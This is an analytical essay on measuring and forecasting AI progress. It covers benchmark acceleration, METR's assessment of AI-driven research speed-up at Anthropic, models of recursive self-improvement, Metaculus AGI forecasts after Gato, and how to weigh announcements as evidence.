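Developers' focus on coding probably explains part of the acceleration. Epoch AI notes that all three measures that show an acceleration consist largely of programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and developers have tried hardest to improve their models. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

Progress did not accelerate on the fourth measure, WeirdML, although it also requires models to write code. Models get five attempts to submit a working program and can't use outside tools, conditions that developers had not concentrated on in training. If the reasoning models had become better at programming in general, their WeirdML scores should have risen faster too. This suggests that the gains partly depended on test conditions resembling those in training. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML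 results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

Generality may still have made the acceleration possible. Reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes succeeds, and broad training on text makes that far more likely. Huan and colleagues' experiment also showed that reinforcement learning on mathematics could improve performance in other subjects, so a new training method could raise scores on many tests. On this account, generality helps explain why the acceleration reached several measures at once, and reinforcement learning explains why it began in 2024. A similar acceleration on tasks that no developer had trained for would be stronger evidence that generality increases the pace itself.

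### A second acceleration at Anthropic

Progress may have sped up again in late 2025, at least at Anthropic. On 5 November 2026, the evaluation group METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR staff had spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about fifteen people and examining internal data on test scores, computing power and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

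The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices in the analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because AECI understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

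Some of the acceleration could come from Anthropic catching up with its rivals. In Epoch AI's public scores, Anthropic's best model improved by about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by about 22 points a year until Fable 5 in June 2026. But Sonnet 4.5 was 3 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5, and Fable 5 was almost 1 point ahead of OpenAI's best model. Without that gain of about 4 points on OpenAI, Anthropic's recent rate would have been about 17 points a year, or 1.3 times its earlier rate. METR acknowledges that it could be overestimating the acceleration if Anthropic's growth before October 2025 was unusually low.

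The best evidence against this objection comes from unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's data included three internal models whose training finished between July and October 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that results from the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change in pace, but that the internal models rule this out. Before those models existed, the estimated speed-up depended heavily on the choice of starting point. When Anthropic first added Mythos Preview to its chart, the estimate was 1.9-fold if the faster period began with Opus 4.5 and 4.3-fold if it began one model later.

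Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a response from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though the exact amount was hard to state.

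### AI that works on AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny reports its guess that AI's contribution to research accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. If progress is twice as fast as before, AI research tools would have raised the pace from 1 to about 1.8, and other causes would have added the remaining 0.2. METR calls this judgement substantially uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

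The companies' own figures suggest that AI does a great deal of research work, but they are hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, though it used its own models to make the ratings. In informal polls, employees who used the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

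METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May and found that a similar staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. The 12-fold figure probably deserves the same caution. People may compare AI with the slowest way of doing a task, or count work they would not have bothered to do without AI.

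Even an accurate figure for how much AI speeds up coding wouldn't measure how much it speeds up research. If coding takes up half of a researcher's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the researcher can do at most twice as much of the same mix of work. METR researcher Thomas Kwa argues that large increases in code per engineer can therefore come with a much smaller increase in useful research. Engineers can test more ideas, but the share of good ideas needn't improve. Others at METR disagree with his analysis.

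Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons in the opposite direction, from the overall pace to the productivity that would explain it. Cotra also works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence. Progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more training computation. If s is the share that normally comes from algorithms, and computation keeps growing as before, algorithmic progress must become x times as fast for the total to double:

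(1 − s) + s · x = 2, so x = 1 + 1/s

If algorithms contribute half of normal progress, x is 3, and if they contribute two thirds, x is 2.5. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computation for experiments matter equally, so algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of labour when computation is fixed. A threefold speed-up then takes nine times the effective labour. Cotra estimates that 4 to 9 times the effective labour is needed, allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it. Cotra then raises the estimate to about 10 times because the easiest improvements run out sooner when research goes faster.

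This is close to the 12-fold figure from the polls, but the agreement depends heavily on assuming a square root. With a labour exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, a threefold speed-up would take about 5 times the labour, and with 0.3 it would take 39 times. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain.

In its risk report of August 2026, Anthropic had been more cautious and found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. By early November, according to Cotra, Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. That threshold requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate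 before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already reached it.

### Could the speed-up sustain itself?

AI can double the pace of research without starting a process that keeps accelerating. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue even if developers added no more researchers or computing power. In their basic model, algorithmic efficiency, which is how little computation it takes to train a model to a given level, affects later improvements in two ways. It makes further improvements harder or easier to find, and it makes AI more capable, which helps with the search. Acceleration sustains itself when

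q + r · u > 1

Each letter is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity from a 1% change in another. q is the direct effect of efficiency on the flow of new improvements, r is the effect of efficiency on AI capability, and u is the effect of capability on the flow of new improvements. If q = 0.4, r = 0.5 and u = 0.8, the total, q + ru, is 0.8. Each advance then helps produce the next, but efficiency grows more and more slowly in percentage terms. If AI becomes so useful that u rises to 1.5, the total is 1.15 and growth speeds up. In older industries, from farming to semiconductors, q alone has been well below 1, and companies have needed ever more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress.

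Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the ECI and estimate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 15%. Reports from AI engineers suggest that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over 15 points, roughly a year of progress at the frontier, gains of 9% per point would multiply productivity by 3.6, compared with 8.1 for gains of 15%. The researchers conclude that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, but that the gain per point had been rising and might soon reach 15%.

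The newer polls at Anthropic could put the return above 15% a point. That would be the case if productivity really doubled between Mythos 5 and the best internal model, and the internal model was less than about 5 points better. Neither the size of that gap nor the accuracy of the polls is public, so this is a reason to take the possibility seriously, not a new estimate.

Fast progress is a poor guide to whether AI research has become self-amplifying. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a model in which research can speed up without becoming self-amplifying, for instance because baseline productivity rises. It can also become self-amplifying before anyone sees it speed up. If companies share improvements, the whole field can reach that state even though no single company has. METR saw no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously limit Anthropic's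 progress over the next 12 months, but its view of these bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

An AI system doesn't have to be very general to speed up AI research. Cunningham and colleagues show that a feedback loop could greatly improve narrow capabilities, such as optimising training code, without much effect on the broad capabilities that matter in the rest of the economy. Breadth would matter more if research came to depend on skills that are hard to train for, such as choosing which problem to work on. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly assists researchers for now, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger part.

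## How forecasters reacted, and how to weigh a claim of generality

Neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's time horizon existed in May 2022, so forecasters had no measured trend to compare Gato with. Many of them recorded their expectations on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events. For a question about a date, each volunteer assigns probabilities across the range of possible dates, and Metaculus combines them. The median is the date by which the crowd thinks the event has a 50% chance of having happened. The medians for two questions about when general AI would arrive became much earlier that spring, but most of the change in one of them came before Gato.

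### Two questions about general AI

The two questions are easy to confuse, partly because the weaker one, now about "weakly general AI", originally had "Artificial General Intelligence" in its title. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested*, posed it in January 2020. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested* gives the original wording, under which one system has to:

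- pass a Turing test good enough for the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges exchange messages with a program and a person and try to tell them apart
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a word such as "it" refers to
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
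- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play

The system must also be "unified". It should be able to explain its answer to an exam question, for example, or describe what it sees while it plays. This rules out a set of specialist models with a script that chooses among them. Metaculus resolves (settles) the question as of the date when someone first publicly describes such a system. A credible statement from the developers that their system could pass is enough. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts vote.

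Metaculus opened the stronger question, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, in August 2020. Manifold's copy of the question, under the same title, describes a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to expose the machine and can send images and audio as well as text. The system also needs expertise in many fields and enough skill with a robot to assemble something from instructions, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*.

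### The falls of April and May 2022

At the start of April 2022, the median forecast on the weaker question was about 2042. DeepMind had just published its Chinchilla paper, and within days Google announced PaLM and OpenAI announced DALL-E 2. On 12 April, Leong (2022) reported a median of 2036 in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*. The median was 2033 by the time of Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022). *Is the world coming to an end in 2033* (2022), a post on New Savanna, records a median of 30 January 2032 on 21 April. That was about ten years earlier than the median at the start of the month, and Gato was not announced until three weeks later.

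When the same blogger looked again on 19 June, the median was 9 January 2029. Gato came out during those two months, so it probably accounts for at most three years of the fall. Other results, such as DeepMind's image-and-text model Flamingo and Google's image generator Imagen, may explain some of those three years.

*DeepMind's generalist AI, Gato* reports a much larger effect, giving a Metaculus date of 2035 for AGI, about a decade earlier than before Gato. It describes a question that includes a Turing test with text, images and sound, which fits the stronger question. A reader quoted in *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines* had recorded a median of 2045 for that question on 20 April. A drop of a decade is therefore about right for that question, though some of it may have come in the three weeks before Gato's release.

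The fall also didn't last. The stronger median was 2036 at one point in July but 2043 in September. It had regained eight of the ten years within about four months, which suggests that much of the fall was a passing reaction.

Alexander found even the April fall odd. He thought the past decade had seen four or five results as exciting, yet the ones behind this fall had halved the time forecasters thought was left. The median forecast on the weaker question had also been 2033 in 2020, before it drifted later. He suspected that people had moved their forecasts partly because others were alarmed. Many Metaculus forecasters read LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, where Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, had just published a very pessimistic post.

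A median can move without anyone changing their mind. In the month to mid-April, the number of forecasters on the weaker question rose from 284 to 354. If each forecaster had picked a single date and all 70 newcomers had picked dates before the old median, the median would have moved from about the 142nd earliest of the original 284 dates to about the 107th. Metaculus also gives more weight to recent forecasts. One forecaster estimated that about √n new predictions can noticeably move the forecast on a question with n forecasters, which is about 17 for a question with 298.

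### The medians since 2022

The first row below repeats the April 2022 readings from New Savanna and from the reader quoted in *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines*. The October 2022 readings come from Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines*, the 2023 readings from The Decoder, and the 2025 and 2026 readings from Metaculus' own question lists.

| Date of reading | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
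|---|---|---|
| 20–21 April 2022 | January 2032 | 2045 |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

*Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023), posted in March 2023 soon after the release of GPT-4, reported that the median forecast for weak AGI was a little over two years away. That date has passed. In the comments, one reader fitted a straight line to the median forecast for the stronger definition of AGI, which had been getting earlier by 5.5 years per calendar year. If that trend continued, the forecast date would equal the current date on 9 October 2025. Using only the data from 2022 onwards, this would happen on 31 October 2023. Both medians then stopped getting earlier, and by June 2026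 they were later than in 2023.

*Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* quotes Yudkowsky calling the crowd's changes of mind "excruciatingly predictable" and wondering whether Metaculus could forecast its own forecast three years ahead. Metaculus had tried something similar with *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020), which was open from July 2020 until 26 April 2022. The crowd's median answer was May 2035, but the top forecasters' date turned out to be June 2030. The crowd had put three quarters of its probability on later dates. This supports Yudkowsky's view, since most of the April fall had already happened when the question closed. But only 81 people had taken part, and some of their forecasts may have been old.

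*Beware boasting* objects that Yudkowsky had not published probabilities to compare with the crowd's. It argues that a record of good forecasting needs many unambiguous, numerical predictions written down beforehand. Another forecaster made the point by giving an 80% chance that the stronger median would move at least five years earlier at some time in the next three years, and an 85% chance that it would move at least five years later. Both happened within months because the median was so volatile.

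The medians aren't always consistent with each other either. In late October 2026, the median Metaculus forecast was 28 months between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI. Counted from September 2027, that puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first general AI. Medians from different groups don't have to add up, but forecasting superintelligence before general AI suggests that forecasters have different things in mind from one question to the next.

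### One system for every test

The weaker question's wording explains one of the largest individual reactions to Gato. One forecaster had expected a qualifying system in 2034, when the crowd's median was 2042, and moved that estimate to 2026 after Gato was announced. The forecaster had mainly doubted whether anyone would try to combine language tasks and game playing in one system. If researchers never found that combination interesting, the question could stay open long after the separate skills existed. Gato did both kinds of task, which largely removed the doubt.

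A simplified example, with invented dates, shows how much this can matter. Suppose a question requires three skills in a single system. A forecaster expects the skills in 2026, 2028 and 2030, but doesn't expect anyone to put them together until 2042. The question resolves when the last condition is met:

date = max(2026, 2028, 2030, 2042) = 2042

If a new system convinces the forecaster that developers will combine the skills as soon as they exist, the forecaster drops the last delay and moves the date twelve years earlier, to 2030. The expected date for each skill stays the same.

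The same happens with probabilities. Suppose AI has a 70% chance of passing each of four tests by 2030. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of passing all four is 0.7⁴, or 24%. If any system that can pass one test can pass them all, the chance is 70%. Evidence that abilities rise together can therefore nearly triple the chance that a question requiring all four passes resolves by 2030, even if the forecast for each test stays the same.

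Similar arguments came up in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters (people who had predicted accurately in earlier contests). Hadshar reports that one question also required a "unified" system to pass four tests, including a two-hour Turing test and Montezuma's Revenge. One team noted that probably nobody would aim for exactly those four abilities, so they might only arrive together as a by-product of a much better system. The team also cited Gato as proof that one system could do diverse tasks. The median forecast for such a system was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among experts.

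In a follow-up survey, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 when it was defined as AI that could cheaply replace human labour. Within the same few months, the same respondents had given a median of 2060 when AGI was defined by the four tests. Changing the definition made more difference to their forecasts than Gato made to either Metaculus median.

Four years after Gato, the doubt it removed looks reasonable again. The weaker question was still open in late October 2026, although the leading models had become far more capable than Gato. At least two of the question's conditions have little to do with ability. The Loebner contest hasn't run since 2019, so someone would have to organise an equivalent test, and a model trained on much of the web has almost certainly seen more than ten SAT exams. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test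 is the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only one with opponents trying to make the system fail.

The Metaculus crowd seems unsure whether the event has already happened. On 26 October 2026, it put a quarter of its probability on dates before 23 September 2026. Some of its uncertainty must therefore be about how to judge existing systems, so the median is not purely a forecast of future progress.

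### Breadth and transfer as evidence

Breadth and transfer have very different likelihood ratios as evidence of fast progress. The probabilities in this table are illustrative. They belong to a forecaster who starts with a 40% belief in fast progress:

| Result | Probability if fast | Probability if slow | Belief if it appears | Belief if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network does hundreds of tasks from its training data | 0.9 | 0.7 | 46% | 18% |
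| Broad training makes unlike held-out tasks much cheaper to learn | 0.5 | 0.1 | 77% | 27% |

If the result appears, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, for the first and 0.5/0.1, or 5, for the second.

Gato was mostly a result of the first kind. Its tests on held-out tasks showed only two small gains over training on the same family of tasks, well short of a result of the second kind. A result of the second kind is less likely than one of the first even if progress is fast, but it is stronger evidence of fast progress because it would be very unlikely if progress were slow.

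The last column explains why unsurprising results can still matter. A forecaster who thinks a result has a 78% chance of appearing, as this one does for the first, should change their belief only slightly if it does and much more if it doesn't. Weighted by those chances, the two possible beliefs average 40%:

0.78 × 46% + 0.22 × 18% = 40%

A forecaster who expects next year's announcements, on average, to make fast progress seem more likely should think it more likely now. This rule applies to probabilities but not to median dates, which can shift predictably even if the forecaster reasons correctly, for instance because each month without the event rules out some early dates.

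Developers also choose what to announce. Suppose a laboratory runs ten independent tests of the second kind and publishes only its best result. If progress is slow, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If progress is fast, at least one success is almost certain. The likelihood ratio falls from 5 to about 1.5, and the belief that progress is fast rises to 51% instead of 77%. Knowing how many tests the laboratory ran therefore helps a great deal.

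### Predictions about a larger Gato

In the online debate after Gato's release, someone asked what Gato could do with 10, 100 or 1,000 times as many parameters and as much data, with the variety of the data increased by the same factor. Training computation grows roughly with parameters multiplied by data, so these versions would need about 100, 10,000 and a million times as much computation. Based on the estimate of $50,000 for Gato, they would cost about $5 million, $500 million and $50 billion to train at 2022 prices.

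One participant gave a 99.9% chance that nobody would build the largest version and a 95% chance that nobody would build the middle one. Both predictions were right. The participant also gave a 50% chance that the largest version could handle almost any problem on the scale of its training tasks, after quick fine-tuning if necessary, and an 80% chance that the version ten times larger "wouldn't suck". Neither forecast can be scored, because nobody built those versions, and the second is also too vague. The person who had asked the question thought that something like AGI would probably take about 1,000 times the scale.

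*What will the scaled up GATO look like?* collected more detailed predictions later in 2022. One participant listed what a Gato-like model would be able to do within two years, or by about the end of 2024:

| Prediction for about the end of 2024 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A context window of about 40,000 tokens | Far too low: Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could take a million in early 2024 |
| In the top 10% of competitive programmers | About right: OpenAI's o1 models reached roughly that level |
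| Some mathematical olympiad problems, perhaps a bronze medal, but not gold | Roughly right, but for specialised systems, which reached silver in 2024 |
| Learning new Atari games about as fast as people | Probably too early: the best models scored below 1% on unfamiliar games in March 2026 |

The participant expected that any AI system that won a medal would do so without solving the combinatorics problems, and the 2024 systems did fail both of the combinatorics problems set that year. These are good predictions for someone who claimed no professional expertise, though the participant was too cautious about AI's memory and too confident about its ability to learn new games.

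Forecasts about Gato's successor are hard to score because none was released under that name. In *What will the scaled up GATO look like?*, Kokotajlo gave a 75% chance that a direct successor would have 5 to 50 billion parameters and a context window two to four times as long as Gato's, and a 90% chance that it would still play new Atari games worse than people. Another participant later became confident that the successor was Gemini. If so, Kokotajlo's range for the context window was much too low, since the first Gemini models could take about 32,000 tokens, 32 times Gato's limit. If Gemini doesn't count, there is no system to check his predictions against.

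The boldest statements of 2022 can't be scored for accuracy. De Freitas didn't say when scale would deliver AGI, and the Next Web columnist's fear that AGI was decades or even centuries away is compatible with nearly any outcome in the next few years.

### Earlier general systems

Researchers had made strong claims of generality before. In the late 1950s, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon built the General Problem Solver, a program meant to separate problem solving from knowledge of any particular problem. It compared the current state with the goal, picked a difference between them, and looked for an action that would reduce that difference. If the action wasn't yet possible, making it possible became a new goal. By 1969, George Ernst and Newell had applied the program to eleven kinds of problem, including logic proofs, integration and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

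But for each kind of problem, people had to describe the objects, the possible actions and which differences each action could reduce. The program also failed to find solutions when there were too many possible sequences of actions. The range of problems it could handle grew roughly in proportion to the work people put into it, which is also the main complaint about Gato's demonstrations. In 1958, Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. No computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997, when Deep Blue, a machine built specifically for chess, did so.

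In June 2017, Google researchers presented MultiModel in the paper "One Model To Learn Them All". They trained one network on eight datasets for recognising images, writing captions, transcribing speech, translating and analysing grammar. The network did worse than the best specialist systems. On the ImageNet test, for example, its top five guesses included the right label 86% of the time, compared with 95% for the best system. But joint training helped with grammar, where data was scarce, raising the share of sentences analysed without any mistake from 11.7% to 14.5%.

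Four days before MultiModel, the same seven researchers and one colleague had published "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer and tested it mainly on translation. Gato and the general models of 2026 descend from that design, not from MultiModel. Anyone who looked for signs of faster progress in the number of tasks a system could do would have wrongly picked MultiModel as the more important paper.

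In 2020, OpenAI reported that GPT-3 could attempt many new tasks when given a few examples in its prompt, with no fine-tuning. Forecasters who took this as a sign of rapid progress in general models were right. Unlike the General Problem Solver and MultiModel, GPT-3 let users add a task with almost no work. Three well-known cases are too few for a base rate, and people remember them because of how they turned out, but they suggest checking how much work the next task would take before counting the tasks already done.

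### Forecasting panels and benchmark scores

A new result can also look like evidence of acceleration because people expected too little. In 2021, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasts of test scores for June 2022. The best model at the time scored about 7% on MATH, a set of competition math problems. The median forecast was 12.7%, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the forecast was 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. But progress in making image recognition robust to deliberate tampering was a little slower than predicted.

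Participants in the 2022 tournament also underestimated AI progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 review, superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts had given 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. On three standard tests, including MATH and MMLU, superforecasters had given chances of about 7% to 20% that models would score as high as they did. The experts' estimates were higher, at about 21% to 44%, but still too low.

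Better language models and training for reasoning caused most of these misses, so they are closer to one or two large errors than to half a dozen independent ones. AI specialists have been wrong in both directions. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares researchers' median predicted dates for 32 milestones with what happened. The researchers expected AI to transcribe speech as well as people in 2026, but Asterisk dates this to 2022. They also expected a program to beat the best StarCraft players by 2020, which Asterisk still counted as not achieved.

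Their median forecast for when AI would match the top competitors in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, was 2051. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a score of 118 out of 120 on the previous year's problems, well above the best human score of 90. The company arranged its own grading, so this isn't a contest result, but 2051 looks about 25 years too late.

Forecasters underestimated progress most on tests with easily checked answers, where developers have concentrated their training. Forecasts about reliability, such as the ones in Alexander's image bet, were more often too optimistic, so moving every forecast earlier would be a mistake. For a new mathematics or programming test, though, a forecaster should expect a higher score than a typical panel predicts, and be less impressed when a model beats the panel's forecast.

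### Checks for the next announcement

When a company presents a system as able to do everything, the first thing to check is the baseline it is compared with. The strongest baseline is the cheapest existing way to do the same tasks equally well, which may be a set of specialists, the previous model in the new harness, or a network trained only on similar tasks. If the announcement compares the system only with an untrained network or an older model, the improvement could have many causes.

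Held-out tasks are much better evidence of generality if outsiders picked them after training finished than if the developers set aside a few themselves. The number of examples the system needed for each task matters more than the number of tasks it can do. The developers should also say how many held-out tests they ran.

Writing down the expected score before looking at a result makes it easier to judge whether the result is surprising. If the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 14.5 points a year, a new leader four months after the last one should be about 5 points better, so a gain of that size fits the trend even if the system looks impressive. A gain of 12 points would be a reason to suspect acceleration, though one score with an uncertainty of 3 points either way couldn't establish it.

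If a forecast date moves after the announcement, the question's wording may be the reason. A forecaster can list the question's conditions and note which ones the new system has made easier to meet. The date can move by years just because somebody has combined existing skills or run the required test, even if the skills are improving no faster than before. Waiting a few months is also worthwhile, since the median for the stronger Metaculus question had recovered most of its fall by September 2022.

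Finally, several announcements may be the same news. If A and B are two results, the evidence from both is

likelihood ratio of A and B = ratio of A × ratio of B for someone who already knows A

Suppose four results appear in one month, and each has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 by itself in favor of fast progress. If they are independent, they raise a 40% belief in fast progress to 77%. But if all four come from one new model, anyone who has seen the first would expect the other three whether progress is fast or slow. Those three then have ratios close to 1, and the belief should rise only to about 50%.
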